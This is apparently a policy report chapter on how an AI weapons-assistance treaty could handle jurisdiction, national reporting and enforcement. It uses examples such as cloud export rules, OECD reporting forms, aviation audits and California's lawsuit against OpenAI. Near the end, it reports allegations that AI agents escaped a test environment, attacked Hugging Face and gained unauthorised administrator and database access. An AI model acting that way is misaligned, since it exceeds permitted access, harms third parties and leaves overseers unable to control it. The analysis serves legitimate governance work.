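Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must punish their nationals for chemical weapons crimes abroad, but this duty covers only individuals. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act goes further and also applies abroad to companies incorporated in the United Kingdom. A British firm that knowingly helped a customer make a nerve agent would therefore commit a crime under British law even if its servers were in Iceland.

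An AI treaty could require every member to do this. But the British offence depends on knowledge, which prosecutors can rarely prove against a company whose chatbot answers millions of people. The UK Bribery Act 2010 is a better template. Under it, a company commits an offence if someone acting for it pays a bribe anywhere in the world to win it business, unless the company proves it had adequate procedures to prevent this. The offence covers British companies and foreign ones that do part of their business in Britain. An AI version would punish a developer whose model gave material help with a weapon, with a defence for developers that had tested the model properly and maintained good safeguards.

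A company could still avoid a test based on incorporation by setting up a subsidiary elsewhere. American export rules deal with this by using the location of the ultimate parent company's headquarters, and a treaty could do the same.

### A developer, a server and a user in three states

Suppose a company in State A trains a model and sells it as a chatbot, but only abroad. The company rents servers in State B to store and run the model. The chatbot helps a man in State C make a nerve agent, which he uses to kill four people. All three states have joined a ban on AI help with weapons, and each has passed laws similar to real ones.

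| | State A, home of the developer | State B, home of the servers | State C, home of the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant laws | Testing duty for models on sale in A; crime of knowingly helping with a weapon | Crime of knowingly helping with a weapon | Crime of making a weapon; testing duty and local representative for any company serving users in C |
| Why they did not stop the help | The company sells nothing in A, and no employee knew about the man | The cloud provider knew only that a customer was running software | The company never appointed a representative and has no staff or assets in C |
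| What the state could truthfully report | A law, a regulator and no known breaches | A law and no known breaches | A law, a regulator and a murder conviction |

Each government could say that someone else was responsible for the failure. State A would argue that the company deployed nothing in A, State B that the company deciding what to deploy was in A, and State C that it had regulated the company as far as it could. All three would get an X in the row for help with weapons on the draft AI matrix.

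Each state's obligations depend on the treaty. If the treaty copies Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires a member to bind companies on its territory, State A has the weakest claim to have met its duty to legislate. The managers decided in State A to release the model, and State A's testing duty did not apply to that decision. If the treaty required only a law against deployment in each state's own market, State A would have kept its promise.

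Under a duty of due diligence, State A would also be the easiest to blame, because its regulator could have questioned the managers and demanded test results before any customer opened an account. State B's position depends mainly on what it knew. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged British warships, reasoning that Albania must have known about the mines. The Court said that states must not knowingly let their territory be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. If police in State C had warned State B about the chatbot and State B had done nothing, it could hardly claim that it had not known. State C could show that it had passed a suitable law and caught the murderer, though its partners might ask why it let an unregistered company take payments from its residents.

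A duty of result would make each state answer for every AI system in its jurisdiction, but lawyers could argue that a system developed in one country, hosted in a second and used in a third falls under any of the three. Negotiators should settle this in the treaty text. The simplest rule would make the developer's home state responsible for testing and release, wherever the company sells. The state hosting the servers would have to cut off a model after a credible warning, and the user's state would have to investigate and share what it found.

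If State A adopted that rule, the company in the example would have to test its model. If the company then moved its headquarters to a country outside the treaty, State B and State C would have to do more, and both would need to know who was running what on the servers.

### Checks on cloud customers

Under a 2021 executive order, the US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed requiring American providers of rented computing power to verify the identity of foreign customers, both when they open an account and while they keep it. Providers would also have to report when foreign customers train large AI models that could be used for malicious hacking. The department had not finalized the rule by March 2025, according to an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024)). A bill that two members of Congress introduced in June 2026 would instead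 let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries (*US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026)).

In November 2026 the government acted against a real version of the three-state problem. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American AI chips, but apparently could rent time on them in Malaysia, Singapore and other countries. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, issued a rule to stop this, and the rule took effect on 19 November.

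The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre gives certain companies more than a set amount of computing power. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the limit as roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule also covers a data centre abroad that changes its customers after the chips arrive, even if its owner had no part in importing them. A supplier must keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers' ownership. If the centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the problem before going ahead (The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)).

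None of the usual grounds of jurisdiction fits this rule perfectly. The data centre, its owner and its customer may all be foreign, and the rule's connection with the United States is the American origin of the chips. Protection of the state is probably the best justification. The American government can make the rule work because data centres want to buy more American chips, and it has threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion.

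The statutory basis is also in doubt. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and that it had asked Congress for new powers over remote access. The House passed a bill granting those powers in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*.

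This rule would do little for a ban on AI help with weapons. A capable downloaded model can run on a server with eight H100 chips, about 1% of the limit. The rule would not cover a poisoner in France or Ohio, because it depends on where the customer's company has its headquarters. It also formally removed an American control, adopted in January 2025 and never enforced, on exporting the weights of advanced models.

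An identity check on every cloud customer would be more useful, but only in some cases. In the three-state example, the provider in State B would have learned that its customer was a registered software company in State A, which would not seem suspicious. The check would help more if the man had rented a server himself to run a downloaded model, because police could then trace him. It would also give State B someone to contact after a warning. Cloud providers cannot judge every model they host, so a treaty should require them to know their customers' names and act on warnings, but leave testing to developers.

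### The June 2026 suspension

A letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users worldwide, which shows how much a developer's home state can do. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the letter arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June and applied even to the company's own foreign employees. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, and both models were unavailable by midnight.

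The government did not have to enforce anything abroad, because Anthropic, which controlled the models, was in the United States. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, objects that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. Anthropic's servers were evidently enough of a chokepoint in this case. The objection is much stronger for models that people can download, because the government cannot recall those by sending a letter.

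Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which draws on Reuters. But the regulation he cited covers military intelligence users from certain countries, and his letter also covered Canadians and Danes.

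The harder legal problem is whether answering a question "releases" technology, because the rule on deemed exports applies only when a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it does not, since the user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. The export bureau wrote in 2016 that merely potential access to technology does not count as a release. The same regulations do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though a skilled engineer could reconstruct the source code from it.

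The government could answer that users can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the replies, which Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing. The essay calls this argument weak, for the same reason that the rules exempt finished programs. It also discusses the law professor Alan Rozenshtein's theory that an individual answer could be controlled technology if someone needs it to develop a controlled item. A detailed answer about nerve agents might well qualify, but Lutnick's letter restricted whole models and mentioned no particular answers.

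Lawfare considered the legal framework at least plausible on its face, and a future letter about weapons might have a stronger legal basis. Just Security notes that the export control statute lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for any activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The department would still have to explain why a chatbot's reply is an export.

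In a letter of 18 June, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the statute's public notice process, whether other models on the market had the same capability, and what would have to happen before the department lifted the restrictions. Anthropic had already argued that other models could find the same software flaws. It wrote that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a "transparent, fair, clear" process in statute. A customer with staff in Canada sued to cancel the order, according to the law firm Mayer Brown.

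The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the restrictions back.

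These terms resemble parts of a good AI law, but they could not count as implementing legislation because they bind one company and rest on a threat whose legality no court has confirmed. The episode was also a warning to other governments that a decision in Washington could cut off their hospitals and ministries overnight. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI.

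### Conflict and coverage

Governments have objected for decades to other countries applying their laws abroad. In 1980, mainly in response to American competition cases, Britain passed a law that lets ministers forbid British firms to comply with foreign trade measures. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official approval. If the EU's AI Office demanded a Chinese developer's records under the AI Act, the company might have to break one law to obey the other.

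Overlapping laws also cost companies money and favour big markets. The EU can make foreign developers appoint representatives because those developers want its customers, but a developer might stop serving a small country that tried the same. If 30 regulators each ran separate tests, they would waste the time of the few people who know how to run them.

But these objections are more about enforcing the ban than about the ban itself. No government orders its companies to help strangers make nerve agents, so a developer can obey every country's prohibition at once. Conflicts would arise over who may see secrets such as model weights, test results and users' conversations, and over who may switch a model off for everyone. Removing the overlap between countries' jurisdictions would not be safe either. In shipping, where owners can register ships in countries with lax supervision, groups of coastal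 states have since the 1980s inspected foreign ships in their ports, whatever flag they fly. Without these inspections, owners could avoid effective supervision by choosing a lax registry.

Existing treaties and laws include ways to manage conflicts over jurisdiction. Under the OECD's 1997 convention against bribing foreign officials, members that could prosecute the same case must consult, if one of them asks, on which country is most suitable. A 2018 American law requires US cloud companies to hand over data they control even if it is stored abroad, but lets them challenge some demands that would break another country's law. It also allows agreements that let governments get data directly from each other's providers, and Britain and the United States have signed one.

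A weapons-assistance ban should therefore let several states prohibit the same conduct, but name one of them, normally the developer's home state, to supervise testing. The draft AI matrix would need a row where each state explains whether its duties cover domestic companies that sell only abroad, foreign companies that serve its residents, and servers that foreign companies rent on its territory. State A would have had to answer no for domestic companies that sell only abroad, and its partners could have asked it to change the law before anyone opened an account.

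## Reports by states and companies to international bodies

In the hypothetical poisoning, State A, State B and State C could each report truthfully and still leave other governments unaware that a company had fallen into a gap between their laws. Someone would have to compare the three reports to see the gap. Several international bodies already collect or discuss reports on AI, but none regularly asks governments how they stop AI systems from helping with weapons.

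### What an outsider can check

A government can report the text of its laws and statistics on their use, a company can report on the risks of its models, and either can report an incident. Outsiders can check some of these reports much better than others.

The text of a law is easy to check from abroad, as the OPCW and the 1540 experts do with weapons laws, but it does not show whether the law is used. Statistics on its use are harder to check because the government compiles them. Where courts are open, readers can compare reported prosecutions with court lists and newspapers. They can also ask why a figure changed or stayed the same, for example if a regulator reported 40 inspections in each of two years despite losing half its staff in between. But inspections that find nothing leave no public trace, so readers mostly have to trust the reported number.

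Outsiders can test part of a company's risk report. If the company claims that its chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, a laboratory abroad can open an account and ask. The laboratory usually can't check how the model would respond without its safeguards, or whether the company ran the tests it describes, because it would need access to the unprotected model and the company's records.

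An incident notice is useful mainly because the recipient didn't already know about the incident. The recipient can sometimes confirm the notice afterwards, for example if the attack hit its own networks or the suspect lives on its territory. But nobody can check a notice that was never sent, so a year without notices proves little, as would an empty summary of incidents in California.

### The Hiroshima process

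The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, launched the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 and drew up a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Since February 2025, the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, has run a reporting scheme for the code in which organisations rather than governments file the reports.

The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, had mostly open questions, such as how an organisation defines and classifies risks. The second version, launched on 28 May 2026, relies much more on tick boxes. The OECD (2026) wanted a simpler form that smaller firms could manage.

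Several questions in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* relate to weapons. A company can tick a box to show that it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The form's examples include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks. The company then explains in its own words how it decides that a severe risk is unreasonable. Other questions cover red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and whether the company shares incident reports with public authorities.

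The OECD asks companies about their practices, but not whether any model has crossed a threshold, what the red team found or how many incidents there were. A company could therefore answer every question truthfully without disclosing that its model had just given a tester step-by-step help with making a nerve agent.

By 30 November 2026 the OECD had published 35 reports for 2026, compared with 25 in the first round. French organisations filed ten, Japanese organisations eight and American organisations seven. The organisations that filed included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, the Canadian developer Cohere, the operator of the Paris metro and a Korean preparatory school. No Chinese company filed in either round. More than 50 organisations had pledged in May to use the new form, but only about 20 had done so six months later. Amazon, which had filed in 2025, and the French developer Mistral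 AI were among those that had not.

The OECD publishes the answers in full without reviewing or verifying them, and warns that taking part does not certify compliance with the code. Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed the practices that 20 organisations described in the first round. In its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the OECD promises another review, based on reports received by 1 September 2026. Such reviews can show which practices are common, but not whether a particular company follows them.

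Full publication also limits what a company can report. The OECD tells organisations to leave out confidential and sensitive information, which would include most detailed results of weapons tests. A ban on AI help with weapons would need a second, restricted channel for these results.

Still, a false tick in a box is easier to call untrue than a vague paragraph. The most useful box for a treaty is the one on whether a national AI safety or security institute took part in the red-teaming, because the institute knows the answer and could contradict the company.

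### The Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. More joined later, as the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records, bringing the total to 20 by February 2025. Each promised to publish a safety framework in time for the Paris summit that month, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below its own thresholds. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt such models, but said formal regulation would have to follow.

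No official body collects the frameworks, so private groups track them. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, it still listed six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework was for AI that runs on devices. The other 12 had published frameworks as promised. Three of the six without one are Chinese, and a ban would need China's participation. Mistral had by then signed the EU's Code of Practice, which also requires a framework, so European officials may have seen one that the company had not made public.

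Publication is easy to check, but outsiders could learn whether a company would hold back a profitable model only if it did so, and perhaps not even then.

SaferAI, a French non-profit, assessed the 12 published frameworks in December 2025. It drew up 65 criteria from risk management in industries where failures can kill people, and scored each company on how well it identifies, analyses and treats risks and assigns responsibility for them. The scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 52%. Hardly any company had put a number on the risk it was willing to accept.

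Low scores don't prove that the companies behave badly, because the researchers graded only documents. A careful laboratory that writes little could score below a careless one with a good policy team. But a company that has never written down a risk limit will find it hard to show that it stayed under it.

### The Council of Europe convention and the UN bodies

The Council of Europe's AI convention is the only one of these arrangements that requires states to report. Under Article 24, each party must report to the others on how it applies the convention to public authorities and private actors, first within two years of joining and periodically after that. The parties will choose the format.

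The convention had 21 signatories by 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). Signing does not make a state a party, and the convention takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members (BABL AI, *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*). The Council of Europe announced that the EU ratified on 15 May 2026, so the deadline for the EU's first report cannot fall before the summer of 2028.

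Those reports will probably contain little about weapons. The convention does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to AI activities that protect its national security, provided the party respects international law and democratic institutions. The security exemption most naturally covers an intelligence agency's model, not a commercial chatbot. But an official who did not want to report could argue that everything to do with nerve agents is a matter of national security. If a treaty banning AI help with weapons copied this exemption, every government would have an excuse to leave the treaty's main subject out of its reports.

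Parties can also choose whether to apply the convention's rules directly to private actors, such as companies, or deal with them by other means, and they declare which. Ukraine declared that it would take "other appropriate measures" for private entities, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. If other parties do the same, readers will have to compare reports on different kinds of rules.

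The General Assembly set up two newer UN bodies by resolution 79/325. According to the UN, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise research. Fudan University describes the Global Dialogue on AI Governance as a meeting where all 193 member states can discuss policy with companies and researchers. The panel prepared a preliminary report for the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The second will take place in New York in May 2027.

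Neither the Dialogue nor the panel collects reports from governments about their laws. The UN's disarmament office, which handles Resolution 1540, is not among the four offices that share the Dialogue's secretariat, according to the UN (2026). The panel could still help with a weapons ban if it recommended a standard way to measure uplift. Without one, each state would report test results in its own units.

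### The US-China incident channel

After Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced that they would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and hold another exchange of views in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both official texts, which match closely except that the American text has "SI", for super intelligence, where the Chinese text has "AI".

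Neither text defines an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked the news agency AFP whether the word covers a stolen model, a computer break-in that used AI, or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the hotline. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, thinks a hotline would help if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in the other country, but finds it unclear how either government would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

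Before the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still listed a direct channel for serious incidents among the aims of the talks (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Afterwards Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody explained what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asked for better communication about AI safety risks. None of these accounts describes a working channel.

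*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a post from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues for a light but formal arrangement for the two countries to notify each other of incidents and share information, which it describes as fairly achievable. It also reports that Bessent expected talks on a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, a goal close to that of a ban on AI help with weapons.

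Suppose a Chinese chatbot company notices that a man in Ohio keeps asking its model how to purify ricin. Only American police can act against him, so the company would have to tell the Chinese government, which would have to tell the US government. It is unclear whether this counts as an incident under the September texts, because the model has not attacked anybody and no infrastructure has failed. A treaty could settle this by listing a credible weapons request from a user in another member state as a reason to call that state.

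Such a call might save lives, but it would be poor evidence of compliance. China would have shown only that one company noticed one user, and the United States could not tell how many others the company had missed or not reported. Governments may also hesitate to report a failure to a rival that could use it against them in trade talks. They are more likely to do so if the treaty promises that a prompt notice will not by itself count as an admission of breach.

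### A draft yearly report

The draft AI matrix records which laws a state has, with some evidence of their use. A yearly report, which could have 14 lines, would record what changed and what the authorities did in the past 12 months.

| Line | What the state would enter | What it could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the law | New, amended and repealed provisions, and court rulings that narrow them | Everything |
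| Regulator | Staff in post, vacancies and budget | Everything |
| Developers covered | Names, including companies that sell only abroad and foreign companies serving residents | Everything |
| Models released | Name, release date, and who tested it for weapons help | Everything |
| Test results | Measured uplift for each type of weapon | Whether the model crossed a threshold |
| Releases held back | Model, reason and dates | The number, and the names after a fix |
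| Incidents | Type, date of discovery and date of report | Totals by type |
| Near misses | The same, for cases where nobody came to harm | Totals by type |
| Users referred to police | Number and type of weapon | The total |
| Charges and verdicts | Offence, court and result | Whatever the court has made public |
| Orders and fines | Company, reason and amount | Everything except technical details |
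| Whistleblowers | Reports received and complaints of retaliation | Totals |
| Requests from other states | Number received, number answered and days taken | Totals |
| State systems | Official who checked them, date, and faults still open | The official's name and the date |

A state would send its unpublished entries to the treaty's secretariat and to named experts in the other member states. It would also attach corrections to the previous year's report, since the OPCW found that governments often unintentionally misdescribe their own laws.

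A completed incident line, with invented figures, might read: "There were nine incidents: one theft of model weights, one poisoning that killed two people, and seven failures of safeguards. The median time from discovery to report was four days." A reader could compare the median with the legal deadline and ask about the slowest case. A line such as "The authorities received and processed all relevant notifications" would give the reader no figures to check.

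The public version should leave out details that would help attackers. For example, if a state published which questions a model had answered when it should have refused, attackers could try the same ones. Totals can also identify companies. In a country with only one frontier developer, reporting "one release held back" reveals which company it was, so a small state might publish one combined figure covering several years.

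A government's own laws may prevent it from filing reports with an international body. California's list of offices that may receive incident reports, for example, includes no foreign government or treaty body. Laws implementing the ban would therefore need a clause that lets the regulator send the information abroad.

### Whether self-reporting is worth having

Self-reporting takes little work. A country with two frontier developers could probably complete the 14 lines with a few officials, who would need most of the figures anyway to run the regulator. Yearly deadlines also make reporting a habit. At least 15 of the 25 organisations in the first Hiroshima round filed again in 2026, although reporting was voluntary.

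Reports also give later investigators something to compare with the facts. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention's voluntary yearly exchange of information when it began in 1987 but left out its secret weapons programme, which is a strong reason to distrust such reports. Russia acknowledged the programme in its 1992 report, however, and other governments then had both versions in writing. Syria's declaration to the OPCW similarly became evidence against it.

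One objection to self-reporting is that it rewards good drafting. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere, gives some evidence of this. In October 2023 the researchers used public information to score ten AI developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, and the average was 37. For the May 2024 edition, 14 developers submitted their own reports, and the average rose to 58. Part of the rise was a real gain, because companies disclosed facts they had never published, but they also knew by then what the graders were looking for. The average fell back to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, which used revised indicators.

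States that report candidly could also look worse than secretive ones. If one state's regulator has 50 staff, counts every near miss and reports 60 incidents, while a neighbouring state's regulator has three staff and reports two, the neighbour's models will appear safer to anyone who compares only the totals. The line giving the regulator's staff numbers partly corrects for this. Partners should also treat a sudden fall in incidents with as much suspicion as a rise.

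The treaty could make it riskier for governments to invent entries by having the secretariat choose four of the 14 lines at random each year and ask for the documents behind them. Suppose a government falsifies three lines and the documents always expose a false entry. The chance that none of the four chosen lines is false is 330 in 1,001, so the secretariat would catch the government about 67% of the time. If the government falsified the same three lines for three years, the chance of catching it at least once would be about 96%.

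Real checks would work less well than this, because a ministry that invents an inspection can also invent the inspector's notes. The secretariat would have a better chance of detecting false entries that someone outside the government can check, such as a company said to have paid a fine or a foreign police force said to have sent a request. It would have almost no chance with the entry on state systems, because the official who signs it works for the government he is checking.

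## Enforcement: laws on paper and laws in use

A government can report truthfully on a law that hardly anyone applies. Partners in an AI treaty would want to know when this happens. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), two of the models for the proposal to certify countries, have long experience of checking whether countries apply their laws.

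### The Financial Action Task Force's two grades

FATF's 40 recommendations against money laundering describe the laws and institutions a country needs. Assessors grade countries on both technical compliance, which means having those laws and institutions, and effectiveness, which means catching and deterring criminals. For technical compliance, they rate the country compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant on each recommendation. MemberCheck's *FATF Mutual Evaluations* explains that assessors judge effectiveness against 11 outcomes and rate each one high, substantial, moderate or low. One of these outcomes, stopping people who spread weapons of mass destruction from raising and moving money, is close to the subject of an AI weapons ban.

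Assessors judge technical compliance from documents. According to FATF's *Mutual Evaluations*, the country under assessment supplies its laws and regulations, and the assessors take about four months to check them against the recommendations. FATF's president appoints the assessors from a pool of trained people, and the country has no say in the choice.

To judge effectiveness, assessors visit the country, usually for two or three weeks. They ask for figures on investigations, convictions and confiscated money, read about individual cases, and interview police, supervisors and bankers. They compare the results with the country's risks, so a small state with a large offshore finance industry has to show more than a small state without one. A "high" rating means that the country achieves the outcome to a very large extent, and a "low" rating means that it hardly achieves it.

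When FATF reviewed ten years of results in 2022, 76% of countries had satisfactory technical compliance, up from 36% in 2012, but only 21% did for effectiveness, as CoinGeek reported. Technical compliance has since passed 75% in every major area of FATF's work, according to NGM's *About the FATF*. FATF also publishes every country's ratings in its *Consolidated assessment ratings*, updated in May 2026, but the 2022 review is still the clearest overall comparison of technical compliance and effectiveness.

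Part of the gap comes from the stricter standard. A country with a moderate rating has achieved an outcome to some extent, so the 21% does not mean that the other countries do nothing. Still, judging these countries by their laws alone would have been much too optimistic for many of them.

Bulgaria's case shows that proving a law works can take years. Bulgaria promised reforms to FATF in October 2023, and by June 2026 it had fixed the remaining gaps in its laws and substantially completed its action plan. FATF still wants assessors to visit and confirm that the reforms have begun and will last before it takes Bulgaria off its "grey list" of countries under closer monitoring. In the current round of assessments, every country also receives a roadmap of corrections with deadlines (FATF (2026)).

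Pressure to show results can also do harm. In 2021 FATF began studying the unintended effects of its standards, including their use by governments to harass charities. If an AI treaty rewarded countries for the number of people they prosecuted, some police forces would probably pursue students who had asked a chatbot a foolish question.

### Aviation audits

ICAO's auditors ask several hundred standard questions about a country's laws, inspectors, technical expertise and supervision, and the country must support its answers with evidence. For example, it might answer one question with a regulation requiring airline inspections, and another with records showing that inspectors had carried them out. The country's "effective implementation" score is the share of applicable questions it answers satisfactorily.

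ICAO's *USOAP Report 2022–2024* gives an average audit score of 68.67% for those years, but only 56.05% for investigating accidents. The worldwide average reached 69.8% in 2025 (Aviacionaldia). ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge* lists the weakest points as resolving known safety problems, keeping enough qualified staff, and regular surveillance. A parliament can't fix any of these just by passing another law. An aviation authority has to pay engineers enough to keep them from leaving for the airlines, and an AI regulator would face the same competition from AI laboratories.

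Countries can improve quickly when they try. Nigeria scored 70.12% in 2023. It then carried out a plan of corrections, which an ICAO team spent eight days in Abuja checking in April 2026. Its score rose to 91.45% (Logistafrica's *Nigeria* (2026)).

A single percentage can hide a serious gap, though. If an AI audit had 90 questions about laws and paperwork and ten about testing models, a government that tested nothing could score 90%. ICAO reduces this problem by publishing each country's score in each technical area beside the global average, in its *Safety Audit Results*. The body overseeing an AI treaty could also publish results by area, and could grade laws and their results separately, as FATF does.

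### California's case against OpenAI

The largest test so far of law enforcement against a leading AI developer began on 16 November 2026, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The suit concerns events in July, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the lawsuit as the first by a state over such attacks.

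The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. According to the complaint, OpenAI knew that its models were good at hacking and behaved unpredictably, yet it removed safeguards during experiments and tested the models in an environment with exploitable flaws. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. Meanwhile, the state says, OpenAI was assuring the public that it ran these tests under strict control.

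The complaint also describes later discoveries, including agents that gained access to foreign government health databases and others that gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems. Bonta alleges that OpenAI did not follow its internal policies and put growth ahead of safety.

Sources differ on what the most quoted number in the case counts. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta's public statement called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", and The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes his office as counting "at least 80 cyber incidents". But a company can lose control of an agent without the agent attacking anyone. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety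 Failures* (2026) points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself, and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. A yearly treaty report that used the figure would need to define what it counts.

The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has told the state. Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and on 29 September served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The state alleges that OpenAI replied with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Bonta's office says "detailed questions" remain unanswered (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*).

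OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told reporters that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. He described "an extensive and transparent effort" since July, including technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for identifying agents that go against the company's instructions. He promised to keep working constructively with the attorney general's office (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)).

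Pusateri is right that the problem is wider than OpenAI. In November, campaign groups including Public Citizen brought their own case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites incidents including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. But a company can't excuse its own failures by pointing to its rivals', and a state prosecutor with few staff has to start with one company.

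His statement does not settle the dispute over the subpoena. OpenAI may have published a lot and still withheld what the state asked for, since a company chooses what goes into its own reports. In September it adopted a policy of leaning towards disclosure even when it was unsure whether an incident was important. The policy is voluntary, so a judge may have to decide what the state is entitled to see.

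Bonta wants a court order requiring OpenAI to monitor its models and test them in secure environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He also wants the company to return money it gained unfairly and give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and he wants each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, to pay $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalty would be $400,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The penalty could be much larger if the court instead counted the people OpenAI allegedly misled. Even so, the order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter more than the fine.

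### SB 53 and the older laws

SB 53, California's frontier AI law, had been in force for about six months when the agents attacked Hugging Face. Yet the caption of the complaint cites only the state's Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on public nuisances, and the introductory paragraphs do not mention SB 53. News reports name the same two grounds.

The state bases its claim that OpenAI misled people about its testing on the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A public nuisance is something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people, and the state argues that the danger from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. California courts have accepted unusual nuisance claims before. In 2017 an appeals court largely upheld a ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was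 dangerous. That may be one reason the state stresses OpenAI's knowledge in its complaint.

A prosecutor might prefer the older laws to SB 53 for several reasons. SB 53's rule against misleading statements covers only catastrophic risk, which has a high threshold of casualties or damage, and most of its reportable incidents require an injury. The allegation that OpenAI broke its own policies fits SB 53 best, but a prosecutor would have to show that the events in July breached the exact wording of a framework that OpenAI wrote. SB 53 also provides for fines, while Bonta mainly wants a court to order changes.

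An earlier dispute shows how much can depend on a company's wording. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disagreed, and said that a passage in the model's safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous language in the company's framework, according to Fortune (2026). The state would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and no public action under SB 53 seems to have followed.

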